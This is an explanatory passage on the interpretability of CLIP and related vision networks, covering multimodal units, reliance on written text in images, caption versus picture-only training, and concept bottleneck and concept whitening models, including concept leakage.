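Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the units respond mainly to geographic regions. Others respond to art styles, such as particular ways of drawing or photographing a subject. OpenAI's announcement of the study also describes a finance unit and three units that appear to count.

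These responses come from convolutional layers, before the attention pooling, so a convolutional unit can respond to one subject in very different forms. The pooling layer may still have influenced what the units learned, because the training signal passes back through it.

The Spider-Man unit also responds to real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the same comics, so it does not strictly represent one individual. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topics, which fits these responses better than the idea that the unit represents a person's identity. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units rather than a separate unit for each person.

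The researchers tested a unit for Donald Trump more thoroughly. They labelled about 650 pictures from across its range of activation, and over 90% of those that activated it most strongly were related to him. This figure measures precision, not recall. Pictures of Mike Pence activated the unit less strongly.

Some evidence also suggests that the network's output depends on these units. When the researchers raised the activation of emotion units on a blank picture, the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. In another experiment, they wrote "$$$" in eight places on ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier that had learned the ImageNet categories from CLIP's activity then labelled 36.4% of the photographs "piggy bank". When they wrote "trash" instead, it chose "waste container" 95.4% of the time. The classifier had learned these categories from photographs, and neither text spells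 out the category's name, so CLIP must represent the texts and the objects partly in the same way.

A list of units gives an incomplete picture of what CLIP represents. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco unit. The concept also did not break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspect that it is represented by a direction or some more complicated pattern in CLIP's activations.

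The region units also resemble the broad features that sparse autoencoders split up. The unit for the United States generally does not respond to the names of American cities, which activate narrower units such as the one for the West Coast. Someone who tested the broader unit only with city names could wrongly conclude that it was unrelated to the country.

### Is CLIP only reading?

A unit could respond to both a spider and the word "spider" because the network connects them in meaning, or because captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture. CLIP's training data are not public, but *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned pictures. It found text in 54.6% of the pictures it examined, and about 60% of the captions for those pictures repeated at least one of the words exactly. So for about a third of the pictures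 examined, a network could get better at matching the picture to its caption just by reading the text in the picture.

CLIP relies heavily on written words in images. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested whether a convolutional CLIP could identify the ink colour of colour names written in a different colour. It gave the colour named by the word 81.1% of the time and the ink colour 16.7% of the time.

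Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, argue that CLIP represents written words separately from the things they name. They placed 150 words on 274 photographs. When people name a picture with a word printed on it, the word slows them down more if it is close in meaning to the picture. The words often changed CLIP's label, but related words were no more likely to do so than unrelated ones. Adding "animal" to every picture changed CLIP's output in much the same way as adding "person". The results were similar for the convolutional versions, including RN50x4.

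However, these measurements concern the network's whole output, so if many units respond to writing and only a few connect a word with its meaning, the first group would dominate. A word might also change the label whatever the picture shows. The piggy bank experiment is hard to reconcile with completely separate representations.

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found that CLIP's picture network connects written words with what they describe, but represents the two with a large degree of separation. They used only this network, in a transformer version, to match photographs of 365 kinds of scene with pictures of the written scene names. It was right 15.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 39.5% when they used the text network for the names.

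CLIP could also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of a random string of letters, it found the same string among 20,000 texts 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. To remove this ability to read, Materzyńska and colleagues then learned a projection, which keeps some directions of the output and discards others. The projection raised accuracy at naming objects from 33.0% to 40.6% on photographs with distracting words added, but lowered it from 56.7% to 50.4% on photographs without them. The directions used for reading are therefore largely separate from those used for objects, but overlap somewhat.

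Arias and colleagues provide more direct evidence about single units. They classified units by the pictures that activated them most and found some that responded to a colour whether it appeared as a written word, as the colour of the letters or as the background. No test picture showed the same colour in two of these forms, so a unit could not qualify just because the forms occurred together. These units appeared in earlier layers than the units for people and topics. Units that responded only to the written name of one colour were more common in deeper layers.

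### Captions, data or architecture?

Besides using captions, RN50x4 is larger than an ordinary ImageNet network, has a different pooling layer, and learned from about 300 times as many pictures. Its pictures came from the internet, which contains many cartoons, posters and screenshots that are rare in collections of photographed objects. Comparing RN50x4 with GoogLeNet therefore cannot show which difference produced the new units.

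Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, isolated the effect of captions more carefully. They trained ResNet-50s on the same pictures with the same augmentations. Some networks had to match each picture with its caption, while others had to match two altered versions of the same picture. The researchers then froze the networks and trained simple classifiers on their activity for other collections of pictures:

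| Training on about 120,000 COCO pictures | Average accuracy on other collections |
|---|---|
| Object labels | 47.2% |
| Pictures only | 56.0% |
| One fixed caption per picture | 57.5% |
| A caption chosen at random from five each time | 61.3% |

People wrote COCO's captions to describe what the pictures show. With 100,000 pictures and captions from the internet, caption training did worse than training on pictures alone. Caption training did better only with more data, and training the picture-only network on additional pictures did not make it perform as well.

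Santurkar and colleagues measured how useful a network's activity was for classification, not what single units responded to. But one of their datasets, Conceptual Captions, could help test whether units respond to a person's identity in both pictures and text. A program had replaced names in its captions with general descriptions, so that "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". Training on these captions would do little to link a singer's face with his written name. If units in the trained network responded to both as often as units in a network trained on the original captions, the names in the captions would not be the cause.

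Captions may matter less with much more data. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained vision transformers on the same two billion pictures with and without the captions. They then connected each network to a language model and tested it with questions about pictures. The picture-only networks matched or exceeded the average score of the caption-trained ones from five billion parameters upwards.

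They also found that a network does not need captions to become good at processing text in pictures. These are the scores of networks with two billion parameters on questions about text and charts:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | 36.1 |
| Pictures only | 26.8 |
| Pictures only, limited to those that contain text | 33.2 |
| Pictures only, limited to charts, tables and documents | 40.4 |

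The language model that answered the questions had learned from text, so it could have supplied the meaning of the words. The scores show that the picture-only networks preserved enough detail for reading, but not that any unit connected the word "spider" with a spider.

A network could in principle learn to connect a thing with its written name without captions. Many self-supervised methods train a network to give similar outputs for different crops of one picture. If one crop of a picture of a packet of peas shows the peas and another shows the word "peas", this training rewards a similar response to both. It would be less likely to connect a face with a name that rarely appears in the same picture.

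There is good evidence that a convolutional network can develop form-independent units, and captions are a plausible cause, but researchers have not yet separated the effect of captions on units from the effect of the pictures. An experiment would separate the two effects if it trained the same network on the same pictures with captions, with labels and with neither, then tested every unit on photographs, drawings and written names. *Language modulates vision* (2025) compares three ResNet-50 networks that differ in this kind of training, but it examines how well they match human brain activity, not what their units represent.

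### What one unit contributes to the output

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, examined the role of the pooling layer in RN50x16, a larger convolutional CLIP. Each of the layer's many attention heads computes its own weighted average of the activation maps and adds the result to the output. The output is therefore a sum of contributions, one for each pair of a unit and a head.

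Unit 624 contributes most to the output for pictures of butterflies, but its largest contributions through one particular head come from pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. A unit's label can therefore omit differences in how the next layer uses the unit.

To test whether one direction could summarise each contribution, the researchers replaced every unit-head pair's contribution with its position along a single direction, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole units reduced accuracy to 66.9%, and even four directions per unit gave only 70.0%. Many pairs remained polysemantic, so dividing a unit's contribution between heads does not always leave one clear concept. The pairs also tend to represent narrower concepts than their units, but a narrower concept such as "butterfly clothing" is no more abstract than "butterfly".

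Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to LLaVA-NeXT, a transformer language model that accepts pictures. They asked another model to describe the pictures and the pieces of text that most activated each of the first 5,000 features. They classified 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, meaning that the picture and text descriptions were similar enough.

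The number of features that count as multimodal depends on how similar their two descriptions must be. Of the 249 features with both kinds of description, 223 qualified at a similarity of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The model in this study also received its text as text, so the features did not have to recognise written words in a picture. The results suggest that features shared by words and pictures are a minority even in a model built to combine them, but these results are weak evidence about convolutional networks.

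### Training units to represent chosen concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It assigns a unit to each concept from the start, so researchers don't have to search for one, as they did for the finance unit in CLIP. One part of the network predicts a score for every concept on a list, such as "orange beak", and another predicts the class from those scores alone. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) explain in *Concepts from Representations* that users can trace a prediction back to the concepts and correct mistakes. If the model scores "orange beak" highly for a bird with a black beak, someone can lower the score and see whether the predicted species changes.

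Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, built a convolutional network along these lines. For a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they extracted 398 phrases from people's descriptions of the birds. They added a layer with one 1×1 kernel for each phrase. The average of a kernel's activation map is the score for its concept, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the species. The training loss is

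L = L_A + λ(L_u + L_m)

where

- L_A is the error in predicting the species;
- L_u is the error in predicting which phrases occur in the picture's description;
- L_m is a penalty if a kernel's activity is closer to another phrase than to its own, or fits its phrase no better in a picture with the concept than in one without it;
- λ, here 0.4, sets how much the concepts count.

For one phrase, the penalty L_u is −log(y) if the description contains the phrase and −log(1 − y) if it does not, where y is the concept score converted to a value between 0 and 1. If y is 0.9 for "red leg", the penalty is 0.11 when the phrase is present and 2.30 when it is absent.

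L_m helps when concepts occur together. Most of the training birds with red legs also had a white patch, and without L_m, the kernel for "red leg" responded to white patches. The table shows the effect of each term:

| Loss | Species named correctly | Kernels' regions that match their phrase |
|---|---|---|
| L_A only | 73.3% | Not applicable |
| L_A and L_u | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| L_A and L_m | 74.9% | 61.9% |
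| All three | 80.1% | 84.1% |

Learning the concepts made the network better at identifying species, probably in part because the descriptions contained information that the labels did not. The figures in the last column come from the ten pictures that activated each kernel most. As with any test based on top pictures, a kernel for "orange beak" could pass even if it responded to every orange part.

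Concept whitening, introduced by Chen, Bei and Rudin in 2020, changes the axes of a layer instead of adding a bottleneck. It transforms the layer's activity z into

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

where μ is the average activity. The matrix W rescales and mixes the units so that they all vary equally and are uncorrelated. Q is a rotation, which training adjusts so that example pictures of the first concept produce high values on the first axis, those of the second concept on the second axis, and so on. The remaining axes have no assigned concept. Concept whitening thus rotates a layer to make its axes easier to name, the reverse of what Network Dissection's random rotation did.

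The method is less suitable for concepts in a hierarchy. Suppose that 40% of the pictures show animals and 12% show dogs. Perfect detectors for "animal" and "dog" would have a correlation of 0.45, because every dog is an animal. Whitening forces the correlation between any two axes to zero, so the two axes cannot both be perfect detectors.

### When a concept score carries other information

A unit trained to represent a concept can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that terns and puffins both have orange beaks, and that a network gives "orange beak" a score of 0.92 for terns and 0.97 for puffins. Both scores are nearly correct, with concept losses of 0.08 and 0.03. But the part of the network that predicts the species can tell the two birds apart by whether the score is above 0.95, which has nothing to do with whether the beak is orange. Someone who reads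 "orange beak" as the reason for the prediction will be misled, and correcting both scores to 1 would remove the information the network was using.

One response to leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the intermediate values that can carry extra information. A network can still pass on extra information by getting some concepts wrong in a consistent way, particularly if the list of concepts is long. Another response is to train the second part of the model on the correct concept labels instead of the predicted scores, so that it cannot learn to exploit small differences between the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that the obvious remedies did not fully prevent leakage.

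Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that leakage occurs partly because the list of concepts is too short to determine the class. If terns and puffins have identical entries on the list, a network can tell them apart only through leakage. Havasi and colleagues added a separate channel for the missing information, which makes the concept scores more accurate. But the explanation is then incomplete, because the prediction depends partly on unnamed information.

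Gong and colleagues try to get a more suitable list from the network itself. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the output of a CLIP transformer, then have language models name them and discard those that are hard to see or irrelevant to the task. They approximate each picture's vector as a combination of the vectors for a few of the remaining phrases, and predict the class from this approximation. Average accuracy across eleven image collections was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a classifier that used CLIP's full output.

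The small loss shows that the approximation keeps most of the useful information, but there could still be leakage, where the weight on a phrase reflects something other than the concept it names. A large enough set of independent vectors can reproduce any picture's vector, whatever phrases those vectors stand for. Using only a few phrases per picture limits this problem but does not rule it out.

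### Discovered concepts and imposed concepts

The units in these networks support different conclusions because some concepts were discovered and others were imposed. Nobody assigned a unit to Spider-Man, so unit 244 is a discovery about what caption training can produce, even though people wrote the captions. Wickramanayake and colleagues assigned a kernel to "red leg" before training. Their result shows that a convolutional network can learn that concept when trained to do so, but not that an ordinary bird classifier would have such a kernel. The concepts in Gong and colleagues' model are partly discovered and partly imposed, because the features come from CLIP, but language models select and name the ones to keep.

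Researchers could impose an abstract concept in the same way, for example by training a "finance" unit on pictures of banknotes, trading floors and share-price charts. As with "animal", the unit would have to respond to kinds of picture missing from its training, such as the brass plate outside a bank, to show that it had learned the concept.
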